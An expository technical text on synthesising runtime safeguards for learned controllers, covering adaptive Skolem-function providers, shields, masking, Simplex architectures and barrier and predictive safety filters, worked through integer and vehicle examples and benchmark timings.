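Other specifications need more than maximum and minimum. If the fitting outputs are those with 2y ≤ x, the closest one to z is z or x/2 rounded down, whichever is smaller, so the function has to divide and round. Akshay, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Presburger Functional Synthesis*, prove that four kinds of operation are enough for every formula of linear integer arithmetic:

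- linear functions, such as 3x − 2z + 1
- the larger of two numbers
- a test that passes on one number if another is 0, and otherwise returns 0
- division by a fixed positive integer, rounded down

A circuit built from these operations is quick to evaluate for its size, but it can be very large. Akshay and colleagues also construct a family of formulas for which every such circuit grows exponentially with the length of the formula, and the best current methods of quantifier elimination scale exponentially too. Akshay and colleagues identify special forms of formula that avoid this growth, but converting an arbitrary formula into one of them can itself take exponential time. These problems did not arise in the benchmarks of Rodríguez and colleagues, where computing the Skolem functions took around 2 seconds.

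Returning the nearest permitted value also limits the kinds of data the method can handle. An adaptive constraint that contains a quantifier requires quantifier elimination, in addition to what the basic controller needs. Quantifier elimination has been available for linear arithmetic since Mojżesz Presburger's work of 1929, but some other kinds of data lack it.

### The running example with proposals

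Suppose the inputs are again 4, 4, 1, 0, 2 and a learned component proposes 3, 9, −5, 7 and 0.

| Step | x | Choice | Outputs that fit the choice | Proposal | Output | Outputs the specification permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | c₄ | 2, 3 or 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 or less |
| 2 | 4 | c₄ | 2, 3 or 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 or less |
| 3 | 1 | c₁ | 2 or more | −5 | 2 | any integer |
| 4 | 0 | c₁ | 2 or more | 7 | 7 | 2 or more |
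| 5 | 2 | c₄ | only 2 | 0 | 2 | only 2 |

The proposals 3 and 7 satisfy the specification, so the controller leaves them unchanged. The proposals 9 and 0 would violate it, so the controller replaces each with the nearest permitted value.

The proposal −5 was safe, since the specification permits any integer at that step. The controller still shifted it by 7, the largest correction of the five, because the Boolean controller had picked c₁, which makes y > 1 true. The output is therefore the nearest value that fits the Boolean controller's choice, which may be further from the proposal than the nearest value that the specification permits.

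### Real numbers and tolerance

Over the real numbers, a closest permitted output may not exist. Suppose that the output y must exceed x and that the proposal z equals x. The proposal isn't permitted, and for every permitted output, the number halfway between it and x is also permitted and is closer to the proposal. The provider formula is then false, and it has no Skolem function. Over the integers, the closest permitted output would be x + 1. The integer proof fails for the real numbers because infinitely many of them lie within any positive distance of z.

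A closest fitting value may not exist when a boundary of the fitting values is not itself a fitting value. Writing the specification with only "at most" and "at least" doesn't prevent this, because a choice can make a literal false, and the negation of y ≤ x is y > x. If the variables in the running example range over the reals, the choice c₄ requires 1 < y ≤ x, and a proposal of 0 has no closest fitting output.

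Rodríguez and colleagues solve this by allowing a small tolerance ε, which can be any fixed positive number:

∀w [ ψ(x, w) → |y − z| ≤ |w − z| + ε ]

Now a suitable y always exists. The distances from z to the fitting outputs are never negative, so they have a greatest lower bound m. A fitting output may not exist at distance exactly m, but one must exist within m + ε of z, since otherwise m + ε would be a larger lower bound. If x and z are both 3 and ε is 0.1, any output above 3 and up to 3.1 is suitable.

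When the proposal z is permitted, the constraint only requires the output y to be within the tolerance ε of z, so the controller may alter a proposal that needed no correction. Adding the condition that y = z whenever z is permitted prevents this. The condition never conflicts with the constraint, because the distance between y and z is then 0.

Rodríguez and colleagues also suggest a procedure that doesn't fix ε in advance. The engineer starts with any function whose outputs satisfy the specification, then generates functions whose outputs are successively closer to the proposed value, and stops when they are close enough. Every function in the sequence satisfies the specification, so stopping early leaves the outputs farther from the proposed value but still permitted.

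### Ties and several outputs

The integer lemma guarantees that a closest permitted output exists, but not that it is unique. Suppose a machine vibrates badly at setting 5, so its specification rules out only y = 5. If the learned component proposes 5, then 4 and 6 are equally close and both satisfy the constraint. A Skolem function always returns the same one for the same x and z, but which one depends on the synthesis tool. If the choice matters, an engineer can add a tie-breaking condition, such as requiring y to be the smaller value.

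Ties can't occur in the running example. Two different fitting outputs at the same distance from z would lie on opposite sides of it. If the fitting outputs are consecutive integers, z would then be one of them, so the controller would return z itself.

When there are several outputs, the engineer has to define distance. For example, suppose the sum of two integer outputs may be at most 10, and the proposal is 6 for each. Three common measures of distance give the following results.

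| Distance | Closest outputs | Expressible in linear arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two differences | (4, 6), (5, 5) and (6, 4) | yes |
| Larger of the two differences | (5, 5) | yes |
| Straight-line (Euclidean) distance | (5, 5) | no |

Linear arithmetic has no symbol for absolute value, but a formula can treat positive and negative differences as separate cases. It can compare sums and maxima of differences the same way, and can multiply each difference by a fixed weight.

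Straight-line distance, which both 2024 papers mention as a possible extension, is harder because it involves squares. A closest output would still exist over the integers, since only finitely many integer points lie within a given distance of the proposal. But AEval couldn't produce a Skolem function to compute it, because AEval handles only linear arithmetic. A more powerful tool for integers wouldn't solve this in general. Squares and addition can express multiplication, since (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab, and no algorithm can decide every statement about integers with both addition and multiplication. For real numbers, quantifier elimination does work with multiplication, but computing the functions would require a tool other than AEval.

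The weights matter when the outputs have different units. Kim and colleagues' robot has two outputs, forward speed and turning speed. Their optimiser minimises only the change in turning speed, which amounts to giving forward speed a weight of zero. A corrected action can therefore be optimal by this measure and still have a forward speed far from the one the learned component proposed.

### Smallest, greatest and smoothest outputs

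The adaptive constraint can also express preferences that involve no proposal. If producing an output uses energy, for example, the smallest fitting output may be best. The constraint is then ∀w [ ψ(x, w) → y ≤ w ], and the running example again outputs 2 at every step. Reversing the inequality makes the provider return the greatest fitting output. For c₄, AEval turned that version into a function that returns x whenever x is at least 2.

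c₁ has no greatest output, because every integer from 2 upwards fits. A constraint that requires the greatest output is therefore impossible to meet, so the provider formula is false and has no Skolem function. A constraint that fails for even one input also makes the whole formula false. Rodríguez and colleagues give the example of y > x over the natural numbers with the constraint y < 100, which can't be met once x reaches 99.

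The engineer discovers this while building the controller, and can then choose a different constraint or return to the basic provider for that pair of class and choice. The other pairs keep their constraints. In one experiment, Rodríguez and colleagues asked for the greatest output under c₄ and the smallest under c₁, so the ideal outputs for inputs 4, 4, 1, 0, 2 were 4, 4, 2, 2, 2.

The earlier design, which runs a solver at every step, handles impossible constraints differently. It treats preferences as soft constraints, which the solver satisfies if it can and drops if it can't. This needs no check in advance, and it lets the engineer combine conflicting preferences if each has a weight. In an example from Rodríguez and colleagues' shield paper, the outputs 1 to 9 are permitted, the original output is 4, and the engineer prefers outputs above 5. Their result is 6, which is correct if the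 preference for outputs above 5 takes priority and closeness then decides among the remaining values. If closeness came first, the result would be 4.

Soft constraints can change while the controller is running, so Rodríguez and Sánchez imagine a robot with an economy mode and a fast mode, each with its own preference. They also suggest that a machine-learned model could choose the preference at each step, depending on what matters most then. The solver would use that preference to find the value.

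#### Staying close to the previous output

If z is the controller's own previous output, the closeness constraint makes the outputs smooth. In the running example, if the last output was 3 and the next inputs are 4, 4, 1, 0, 2, the outputs are 3, 3, 3, 3, 2. The controller changes its output only at the last step, where 3 is no longer permitted.

The provider compares the current and previous outputs outside the specification, so this doesn't break the rule that a literal can't compare values from different steps. The provider receives the previous output as an ordinary number from a memory outside the synthesised parts. Its formula must be true for every z, including values that could never be a previous output, so checking it involves only a single step. The Boolean controller doesn't plan for the constraint.

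That limits what smoothing can guarantee. Over the integers, the provider can always choose the permitted output closest to the previous one, but it can't always stay within 1 of it. For example, c₄ with x = 4 has no fitting output within 1 of 100. Similarly, if y must exceed x, the provider can keep the outputs rising forever by also exceeding the previous output each time, but it can't guarantee that they keep falling. If x = 5 and the previous output was 3, no number is both above 5 and below 3. An engineer who needs a firm limit on each jump has to put it into the specification and use a method that compares values across time, such as the CEGRES algorithm of Rodríguez and colleagues.

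The value of z can also summarise a longer history, such as the average or the highest past output. Rodríguez and Sánchez tried the sum of all previous outputs as a target. For the inputs 4, 4, 1, 0, 2 they report the outputs 2, 4, 1, 6, 8, but the last of these can't be right, because x = 2 directly after a low input permits only the output 2. With the Boolean controller used here, the outputs would be 2, 2, 4, 8, 2, where the last output is 2 even though the target at that step is 16.

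### Why no proposal can break the specification

Rodríguez and colleagues prove that every run of the adaptive controller satisfies the specification, whatever value z takes at each step. As before, this assumes a correct Boolean controller and partitioner. It also assumes that the provider formula is true for every pair of class and choice. The proof adds little to the one for the basic controller:

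1. The partitioner reads only the input x. The Boolean controller reads only the class of x and its own memory. Neither receives z, so for a given sequence of inputs the choices are the same with any proposals.
2. The provider's output fits the current choice for every z.
3. Every literal therefore has the truth value that the Boolean controller picked for it, and the rest of the earlier proof applies unchanged.

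Formally, z is another input from the environment, so the theorem holds even if an opponent chooses it. The guarantee therefore covers a learned component that is poorly trained, has a software fault or is controlled by an attacker. If such a component proposed −1,000,000 at every step of the running example, the controller would output 2 every time. A malicious component could still make the controller return the least useful permitted output, but not one that isn't permitted.

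The proposals may affect later inputs, because the outputs act on the world. For example, a drone that flies at a faster proposed speed will meet different obstacles. The theorem still applies, because it holds for every sequence of inputs, including those that depend on earlier outputs. Because of the theorem, engineers can also retrain or replace the learned component without repeating the synthesis or the proof.

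### How fast and how exact the provider is

At the end of an appendix, Rodríguez and colleagues propose using the provider with a learned component, but they did not test this, and they leave further applications outside the scope of their paper. Their closeness experiments used randomly generated points as targets, with no trained program and no task for one to perform, so the results cover only the provider's speed and exactness.

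The experiments ran for 10,000 steps on each benchmark. They compared a solver that tries to find the closest output at every step with Skolem functions that have the closeness constraint built in. The times are averages per step for the provider and exclude the much slower partitioner.

| Benchmark | Solver | Skolem functions | Solver outputs that differed from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicle charging | 129 µs | 2.18 µs | about 2% |
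| Food processor | 173 µs | 2.81 µs | about 3% |
| USB device | 313 µs | 6.00 µs | about 6% |
| Aviation sensors | 298 µs | 4.73 µs | about 11% |
| Autonomous train | 270 µs | 4.92 µs | about 15% |

The Skolem functions were between 52 and 63 times faster than the solver. Finding the closest permitted value added almost nothing to their running time. On the same benchmarks, the basic functions took between 1.89 and 5.19 µs, and the closest-point versions were slightly faster on three of the five. Running times also differed little between integers and real numbers. On artificial specifications with three to six literals, the closest-point functions took 2.00 to 3.38 µs over the integers and 2.02 to 3.45 µs over the reals.

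These times apply once the Skolem functions have been computed. In the experiments, the program computed each function the first time its pair of class and choice came up, then reused it. A controller that has to answer within microseconds from its first step would need all its functions computed in advance. Rodríguez and colleagues call this option less efficient, presumably because some pairs may never occur.

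The last column shows that the solver failed to return the ideal output between 2 and 15 per cent of the time, while the Skolem functions always returned it. The solver's outputs still satisfied the choice, but with a learned component, the controller would sometimes move a proposal further than necessary.

Rodríguez and colleagues expect the solver to miss more often under tighter time limits, because it will satisfy fewer of the preferences before time runs out.

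## Correcting compared with blocking, replacing and filtering

The adaptive controller is one of a family of safeguards that sit between an untrusted controller and the machine it steers. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) define such a safeguard as a function that takes the state of the system and a desired command and returns the actual command. It must keep the system safe and, as far as safety allows, keep the actual command close to the desired one. The provider from the last section fits this definition. Its formula, max(2, min(x, z)), has the same form as max(−1, min(1, u)), the clamp that Hobbs and colleagues use to keep a command within a motor's limits.

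Some shields correct unsafe actions, as this controller does, so the common description that shields block and the controller corrects is too simple. The 2025 review by Könighofer and colleagues defines shielding as "blocking" unsafe actions, but also describes shields that overwrite an unsafe action with a safe one, possibly a similar one. Some shields return the closest permitted value, using the same construction as the adaptive controller. The distinction is clear only for safeguards that refuse an action without replacing it.

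*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts safeguards by what they do to the learner's action. Masking removes unsafe actions before the learner chooses. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one that may not resemble it. Projection changes an unsafe action to the closest safe one.

### A vehicle approaching a line

An example shows how the designs differ. A vehicle is at position x = 0.5 metres and must never go below x = 0. The command u sets its velocity in metres per second, and the learned component proposes u = −2.

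Suppose the vehicle holds each command for one second. Its next position is then x + u, so the proposal would take it to −1.5. A command keeps the vehicle on the safe side of the line exactly when u ≥ −x, which here means u ≥ −0.5. The vehicle can always stop by setting u to 0, so after any safe command it still has a safe command available.

Most machines, like the car heading for a cliff, cannot stop at once, so their safeguards have to predict further ahead. If the vehicle in the example could slow by at most 1 metre per second each second, it would have to be travelling at 1 metre per second or less when it was half a metre from the line to stop before crossing it.

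### Refusing an action

The simplest safeguard stops the program when it is about to break a rule. Bloem and colleagues mention one such method and others that suppress actions or delay them until the run is known to be safe. They reject all of these for controllers that must produce an output at every step, because the safeguard can't halt, wait or skip a step.

Blocking an action is safe only if what the system does without a new command is safe. If a monitor discards the vehicle's command of −2, the result depends on what the motors do next. If they stop, the vehicle stays at 0.5. If they repeat the last command, and that was −1, the vehicle ends up at −0.5, on the wrong side of the line, even though the monitor caught the unsafe command.

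Masking avoids this problem by acting before the learner chooses. Alshiekh and colleagues call their version a preemptive shield. At each step, it gives the learner the set

{ a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }

Here g is the shield's current state, l is the latest observation, and δ gives the state that follows action a. W is the winning region, the set of states from which the specification can be satisfied forever. The learner may choose any action that leads to a state in W.

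Suppose the vehicle has only five commands: −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The shield allows 0, 1 and 2. Many learned components assign a probability to each command, and the mask sets the probabilities of the unsafe commands to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 100%. If the original probabilities were 60%, 10%, 20%, 10% and 0%, the mask raises the probability of command 0 to about 67% and that of command 1 to about 33%.

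Masking is harder when the command can be any number in a range. Krasowski and colleagues propose scaling the whole range down to its safe part, but their formula requires both ranges to have the same midpoint. If commands run from −2 to 2 and those from −0.5 to 2 are safe, the formula can use only −0.5 to 0.5. It divides each command by four, so −2 becomes −0.5, but 2 also becomes 0.5 even though it was already safe. They know of no efficient general method for safe sets that differ much from such a centered range.

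### Replacing an unsafe action

A post-posed shield acts after the learner has chosen an action a. As Alshiekh and colleagues define it, the shield leaves a unchanged if δ(g, l, a) is in W, and otherwise replaces it with a different action a′ that leads to W. They describe a′ as "arbitrary but fixed", so it may be unrelated to a. For the vehicle, a′ could be 0, 1 or 2. If it were 2, the vehicle would drive away from the line at full speed even though the learner had chosen to approach it.

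A mask already provides most of what a post-posed shield needs. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds such a shield by picking one of the actions the mask allows, preferably the learner's own action if it is allowed.

A better way to pick the replacement, suggested by Alshiekh and colleagues, is for the learner to submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. If the vehicle's list is −2, −1, 1, 0 and only 0 and 1 are safe, the shield picks 1, although 0 is numerically closer to −2. The ranking reflects which actions the learner expects to work well, while numerical distance does not. Krasowski and colleagues also list random sampling from the safe actions and a separate failsafe controller as options.

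The original shields of Bloem and colleagues are designed to change outputs as little as possible, but they measure change by the number of steps altered rather than by numerical distance. Their k-stabilising shield may deviate from the protected design's output for at most k steps in a row once the design has made a violation unavoidable. If a second violation occurs during that period, the shield may enter a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the specification but no longer limits its changes.

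In the road crossing example, if the design turns both lights green, the shield can change the farm road's light, the highway's light or both to red, provided the previous lights permit it. Each option counts as one deviation, even though the last changes two lights. By the same measure, changing the vehicle's command from −2 to −0.5 counts as one deviation, just as changing it to 2 does.

After a correction, any of the permitted outputs could be the one the design should have produced. The shield tracks all of them and eliminates possibilities as further outputs arrive, so that it doesn't treat a later, correct output as another mistake. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) uses the same framework, in which a shield may deviate only once a violation is unavoidable, but presents a different way of returning control to the design.

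### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture keeps a second controller in reserve. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple controller that is safe, and a monitor that selects which one runs the system. Engineers first used the design to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running. They now also use it around learned components, but must design the switching rule separately for each system.

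In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), the monitor hands control to a simple controller if the system could leave its safe region before the next update. A command of −2 would take the vehicle out of that region in that time, so the monitor switches. If the simple controller always stops the vehicle, the command becomes 0.

Traditional Simplex differs from a post-posed shield mainly in what happens at the next step. A post-posed shield checks each new action separately, so it would let the learner drive away from the line one second later. In traditional Simplex, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the simple controller keeps control permanently. The vehicle would stay at 0.5 whatever the learner output. That paper adds a way to switch back to the learned controller and to retrain it after a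 failure. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also returns control once the system is safe and stable.

Switching between controllers can be abrupt. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) describes the classical design as a weighted sum in which one controller has weight 1 and the other 0, and proposes intermediate weights to smooth the transition. But a blended command can be unsafe. A mixture of −2 and 0 keeps the vehicle behind the line only if the learned command has a weight of at most 0.25.

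Simplex normally requires a proof that the simple controller is safe, which rules out many controllers that work well in practice. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks made while the system is running. In one of its case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands.

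### Projecting onto the safe commands

Projection is the category closest to the adaptive controller. For a proposal a in state s, the safeguard solves

minimise dist(a, â) subject to φ(s, â) = 1

where φ(s, â) is 1 if a check has verified the action â as safe in state s. The designs differ mainly in how they carry out this check.

#### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state, and the system is safe while that number is at least zero. The filter limits how fast h may fall, and the limit becomes stricter as h approaches zero:

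dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. For the vehicle, the natural choice is h = x. Its rate of change is the velocity u, and with α(h) = h the rule becomes u ≥ −x. The filter therefore changes −2 to −0.5. (Krasowski and colleagues print the condition without the minus sign. For the vehicle, that would require u to be at least 0.5 and force it to drive away from the line.)

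If the filter updates continuously and the learner keeps proposing −2, the vehicle slows down as it approaches the line. Its position after t seconds is 0.5e^(−t), which never reaches zero. If each command lasts one second, the vehicle stops exactly at the line. If each command lasted two seconds, a command of −0.5 would take the vehicle past the line to position −0.5. A rule derived for continuous time therefore also requires a controller that updates fast enough.

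With shorter steps, the barrier rule is stricter than the safety requirement. If commands lasted a tenth of a second, −2 would move the vehicle only to 0.3, where it could still stop. A minimally interfering shield would accept the proposal, but the barrier filter would still change it to −0.5. The engineer can relax the rule by changing α. With α(h) = 4h, the filter would accept −2 at this position.

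The optimisation is fast for many physical systems. If the command enters the equations of motion linearly and distance is Euclidean, the problem is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle efficiently. Finding a suitable h is harder, particularly if obstacles move.

#### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter searches for a sequence of commands that keeps every predicted state safe and leaves the system in a terminal set, a region in which a known controller can keep the system forever. From these sequences, it picks one whose first command is closest to the learned controller's proposal. It applies that command and plans again at the next step.

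For the vehicle, the terminal set can be every position with x ≥ 0, because stopping keeps the vehicle there. The closest command that begins a safe plan is again −0.5. The method is more useful for a vehicle with weak brakes, since the plan can include the whole braking manoeuvre.

If the solver finds no plan at some step, the filter continues with the previous plan, which already leads to the terminal set. Krasowski and colleagues recommend this kind of backup for projection in general, because small numerical errors sometimes made their optimisation problems unsolvable.

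### What distinguishes the adaptive controller

For the vehicle, an engineer could give the specification □(u ≥ −x) to the method of Rodríguez and colleagues. The only literal must always be true, and the closest fitting output is

h(x, z) = max(−x, z)

A proposal of −2 therefore becomes −0.5, as with the two filters. The limit −x is permitted, so a closest safe value exists even over the real numbers. Designs other than the adaptive controller can thus also return the nearest safe value, and the important differences are in how the designs decide what is safe.

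A barrier filter starts from a condition on the state that must hold at all times, whereas the adaptive controller starts from a temporal formula, which can also relate different steps. In the running example, a low input at one step sets a lower bound on the output at the next, and the Boolean controller handles this bound automatically. An engineer could get the same effect in a filter by adding a memory of the last input to the state, but would have to work out what to store and derive the rule by hand.

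The filters have the equations of motion built in, whereas the adaptive controller has only the information in its specification. The obvious specification for the vehicle, □(x ≥ 0), is not realisable, because x is an input and nothing in the formula prevents the environment from setting x to −1. The engineer must either work out the rule u ≥ −x first or add an assumption about motion, as Kim and colleagues do for their robot.

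The table compares the designs on four questions and gives the result for the vehicle. The mask and the post-posed shield use the five whole-number commands, and the Simplex fallback stops the vehicle.

| Safeguard | When it intervenes | What it returns | If no proposal arrives | Model it needs | Vehicle's command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting monitor | On a violation | Nothing | No output | None beyond the rule it checks | Depends on the motors |
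| Mask | At every step, before the learner chooses | A set of safe actions | No action chosen | Finite model of the environment | 0, 1 or 2, chosen by the learner |
| Post-posed shield | Only on an unsafe action | One safe action | Needs a substitute proposal | Finite model of the environment | 0, 1 or 2, chosen by the shield |
| Simplex | When danger is imminent, and until it switches back | The fallback's command | Fallback can take over | Safe region, switching rule and trusted fallback | 0 |
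| Barrier filter | Only if a command breaks the barrier rule | Nearest command that obeys the rule | Needs a substitute proposal | Equations of motion and a barrier function | −0.5 |
| Predictive filter | Only if no safe plan begins with the command | Nearest command that begins a safe plan | Can follow its stored plan | Equations of motion and a terminal set | −0.5 |
| Adaptive controller | Computes the output at every step | Nearest value that fits the current choice | Can use the basic provider | Specification, including any physics it relies on | −0.5 |

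The finite model in the table is the one that Alshiekh and colleagues use. It can be coarse, as long as it covers everything the real environment might do. In their water tank example, the tank holds 100 litres, up to 2 litres flow in per second, and an open valve must stay open for three seconds. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when there are more than 93 litres in the tank, and the model doesn't need to include the heater's energy use. The original shields of Bloem and colleagues have no model of the environment and allow for every sequence of inputs.

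The adaptive controller also has less of an advantage than it seems to when the learned component stops producing outputs. The basic provider needs no proposal, so the controller can continue by itself. The adaptive provider can also continue if a timer supplies an arbitrary number for z, since the specification holds for every z. But a post-posed shield or a barrier filter can likewise take an arbitrary substitute as its proposal and correct it if necessary. In all these cases, the output is safe but may not be useful.

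Simplex is better prepared for the main controller to stop producing outputs, because its fallback is a complete controller. In *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), both controllers receive the sensor data and compute their own outputs at all times, so a command from the safe controller is ready if an attack disables the complex controller.

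### Shields in 2025

Könighofer and colleagues trace shielded reinforcement learning to work published in 2018. Researchers first applied it to computer games and have only recently applied it to robotics and autonomous driving. Current methods can handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far larger ones. Their review lists the numerical shields based on Rodríguez and Sánchez's work among several ways to deal with continuous values.

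The review also shows how the categories overlap. If a system is outside the winning region, a shield cannot guarantee that any action is safe. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a predefined fallback for this case, such as braking or landing, which makes the shield partly resemble Simplex.

Many recent shields no longer guarantee absolute safety, because some accidents cannot be ruled out, such as a drone's collision with an aircraft that behaves erratically. These shields treat an action as safe if the probability of an accident within a set number of steps does not exceed a limit, assuming the safest possible behaviour after that action. The total risk can still exceed the limit. In the review's example, the limit is 10% over four steps, and at each step the learner can take a safe action or one with a 10% risk. The shield permits the risky action every time, because the learner could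 avoid risk from then on. A learner that takes it four times has an accident with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

Shields that track past risks can avoid this, but they are harder to compute and tend to be more restrictive. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Le Court et al., 2025) adds information to the state and restricts the learner's actions accordingly. If the dynamics relevant to safety are known, this gives a strict guarantee on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, both during and after training.

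### Choosing between them

Staying close to the main controller's proposed command makes sense only if that command is reasonable. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at almost nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A filter that stayed as close as possible to the pilot's last command would have been a poor substitute. Simplex and similar designs suit cases in which the main controller may have failed completely.

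A fallback that stops the vehicle can also leave a larger margin. If the learner keeps outputting −2, designs that return the nearest safe value take the vehicle to the line and hold it there, while the fallback stops it half a metre away. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that shields that wait until the last moment to act can make a system oscillate at the edge of its safe region.

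Masking is attractive when the learner is still in training, because the learner makes the final decision and can find out which safe action works best. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents that trained with a shield learned near-optimal behaviour within its limits. A shield added after training could reduce performance more, because it might contradict what the agent had learned. The same risk applies to any safeguard placed around a finished component, including the adaptive controller.

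A post-posed shield is often the only option, because masking requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Versions of two widely used algorithms, proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, accept such a list, but a purchased component may not. A post-posed shield works with any component that outputs an action, and the component doesn't need any information about the shield.

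Krasowski and colleagues had the best experience with replacement and recommend projection mainly to engineers who already have a barrier function or a predictive controller. One of their objections to projection does not apply to the adaptive controller, because it evaluates a precomputed function instead of solving an optimisation problem while it runs. This controller is most useful when the outputs are numbers and the rules connect several time steps.

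Sometimes a safeguard should refuse an action instead of correcting it. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a distance between actions may not exist, especially if the actions are discrete. Suppose a pharmacy machine identifies medicines by number, and the learned component requests number 17, which the patient must not have. The nearest permitted number, 18, may be a completely different drug. A safeguard that substituted it would satisfy its specification but could still harm the patient.

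Refusing is also better if a person should decide and there is time to ask. If a program proposes a payment of 50,000 euros and the limit is 10,000, paying 10,000 is the closest permitted action but probably not what anyone wants. Holding the payment is safe, and a reviewer may raise the limit or find a mistake. The reviewer needs to know why the safeguard held the payment. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses small decision trees to explain which actions a shield allows in the current situation and why it classifies the others as unsafe.

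## Why a safe proposal may still be changed

A safe proposal can change for two reasons. The designer may want the change, for instance to keep the outputs smooth. Or the Boolean controller, which follows a single strategy, may have made a choice that excludes the proposal, as in the running example, where the controller changed −5 to 2. Rewriting the adaptive constraint doesn't help in the second case.

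### Changes the designer asks for

An adaptive constraint can use several outside numbers, so the provider can receive both the proposal z and the previous output p. Suppose a motor wears out faster if its setting jumps, and the designer wants each output to be within 10 of the previous one where possible. The constraint selects the output closest to z from the fitting outputs within 10 of p. If there are none, it selects the fitting output closest to p. If x stays at 100, the last output was 20 and the learned component keeps proposing 60, the controller outputs 30, 40, 50 and then 60. The specification permitted 60 from the start, so the delay is due only to the designer's preference.

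Designers can also write such preferences into the specification. Rodríguez and colleagues did this in their work on shields for the TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that finds its way to a target using distance sensors. A neural network sets its forward and turning speeds. Five safety rules keep the robot away from obstacles. One predictability rule forbids turning sharply while speeding up, and another forbids speeding up sharply while turning. An efficiency rule forbids turning when the target is straight ahead and the way is clear. The table gives the combined results for five runs in which the robot reached its target, with 1,329 actions in total.

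| Rules in the specification | Actions the shield changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 254 | 19% |
| Safety and efficiency | 408 | 31% |
| Safety and predictability | 465 | 35% |
| All three | 619 | 47% |

The shield changed more than twice as many actions when it enforced all the rules as when it enforced only the safety rules. Most of the additional changes were unrelated to collisions.

### The winning region

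A Boolean controller picks one choice for each class of inputs. The winning region keeps every choice after which the specification can still be satisfied forever. For a safety specification, this region consists of a finite set Q of states, a set I of initial states and a table T. For a state q and an input class e, T(q, e) lists every pair (q′, c) of a permitted choice c and the state q′ that follows it. The table contains every winning strategy.

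The running example needs two states. In the "floor" state, the previous x was below 2, so y must now exceed 1. In the "free" state, this requirement does not apply. An input below 2 leads to "floor" and any other input leads to "free".

| State | Input | Choices in the region | Outputs they permit | Controller's choice | Outputs it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | x ≤ 0 | c₁, c₂, c₃ | any integer | c₁ | 2 or more |
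| Free | x = 1 | c₁, c₂ | any integer | c₁ | 2 or more |
| Free | x ≥ 2 | c₄, c₆ | x or less | c₄ | 2 to x |
| Floor | x ≤ 1 | c₁ | 2 or more | c₁ | 2 or more |
| Floor | x ≥ 2 | c₄ | 2 to x | c₄ | 2 to x |

The controller treats both states alike, as if there were always a floor, which is why it rejected −5.

To compute the region, an algorithm starts with every state and every move that doesn't immediately break the specification. It deletes any state in which some input has no remaining move, along with the moves that lead to that state, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the running example, it deletes nothing. In the version with y < x, which no controller can satisfy over the integers, the input x = 2 has no valid output in the "floor" state, so the algorithm deletes that state. Low inputs in the "free" state then have no remaining moves, so it deletes "free" as well. The region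 is empty, which confirms that the specification is unrealisable.

Finding the winning region takes more work than finding a controller, because a search for a controller can stop at the first winning strategy. Many synthesis methods for numerical specifications don't try to find the region. *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) aims to find exact winning regions for games over numbers, and lists several other methods that guarantee neither an exact region nor a controller that permits as much as possible.

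### Two ways to build a shield over numbers

At the AI conference AAAI in 2025, Rodríguez and colleagues published two designs for shields with numerical inputs or outputs, which they call shields modulo theories. A "theory" here is a kind of data together with its operations, such as the integers with addition.

#### A shield built on one controller

This shield has the same partitioner, Boolean controller and provider as before, plus a test:

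1. The partitioner finds the class of the input x, and the Boolean controller picks a choice c.
2. The shield tests whether the proposal fits c.
3. If it does, the shield outputs the proposal. Otherwise, the provider computes a value that fits c.

In an example from the paper, the choice requires y to exceed both 2 and x, and x is 5. A proposal of 4 is above 2 but not above 5, so the shield replaces it, perhaps with 6.

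If the provider returns the closest fitting value, this shield has the same outputs as the adaptive controller, including the needless corrections. Both designs then leave a proposal unchanged if it fits the choice and otherwise replace it with the nearest value that fits.

#### A shield built on the winning region

The other design keeps a set of current states, which at the start is I. At each step, it works as follows:

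1. The partitioner finds the input class e. The shield evaluates every literal on the input and the proposal, which gives the one choice c that the proposal would make.
2. If T(q, e) contains c for some current state q, the shield outputs the proposal.
3. Otherwise, the shield takes a different choice that some current state allows, and the provider computes a value that fits it.
4. The new set contains every state to which the choice actually made can lead from any of the current states.

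The shield tracks a set of states because the same choice can lead to several, each for a different way of meeting the rest of the specification. Suppose a rule requires y to exceed 1 at one of the next two steps. The region may have one state for meeting the rule at the next step and another for meeting it at the step after. The shield keeps both to avoid committing to one too early, then drops whichever state the next output rules out. In the running example, the set always contains exactly one state.

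This shield satisfies the specification with any learned component. At every step, the outputs so far correspond to at least one path through the region, and no such path contains a violation. Since every violation of a safety specification occurs within finitely many steps, the complete run can't contain one either.

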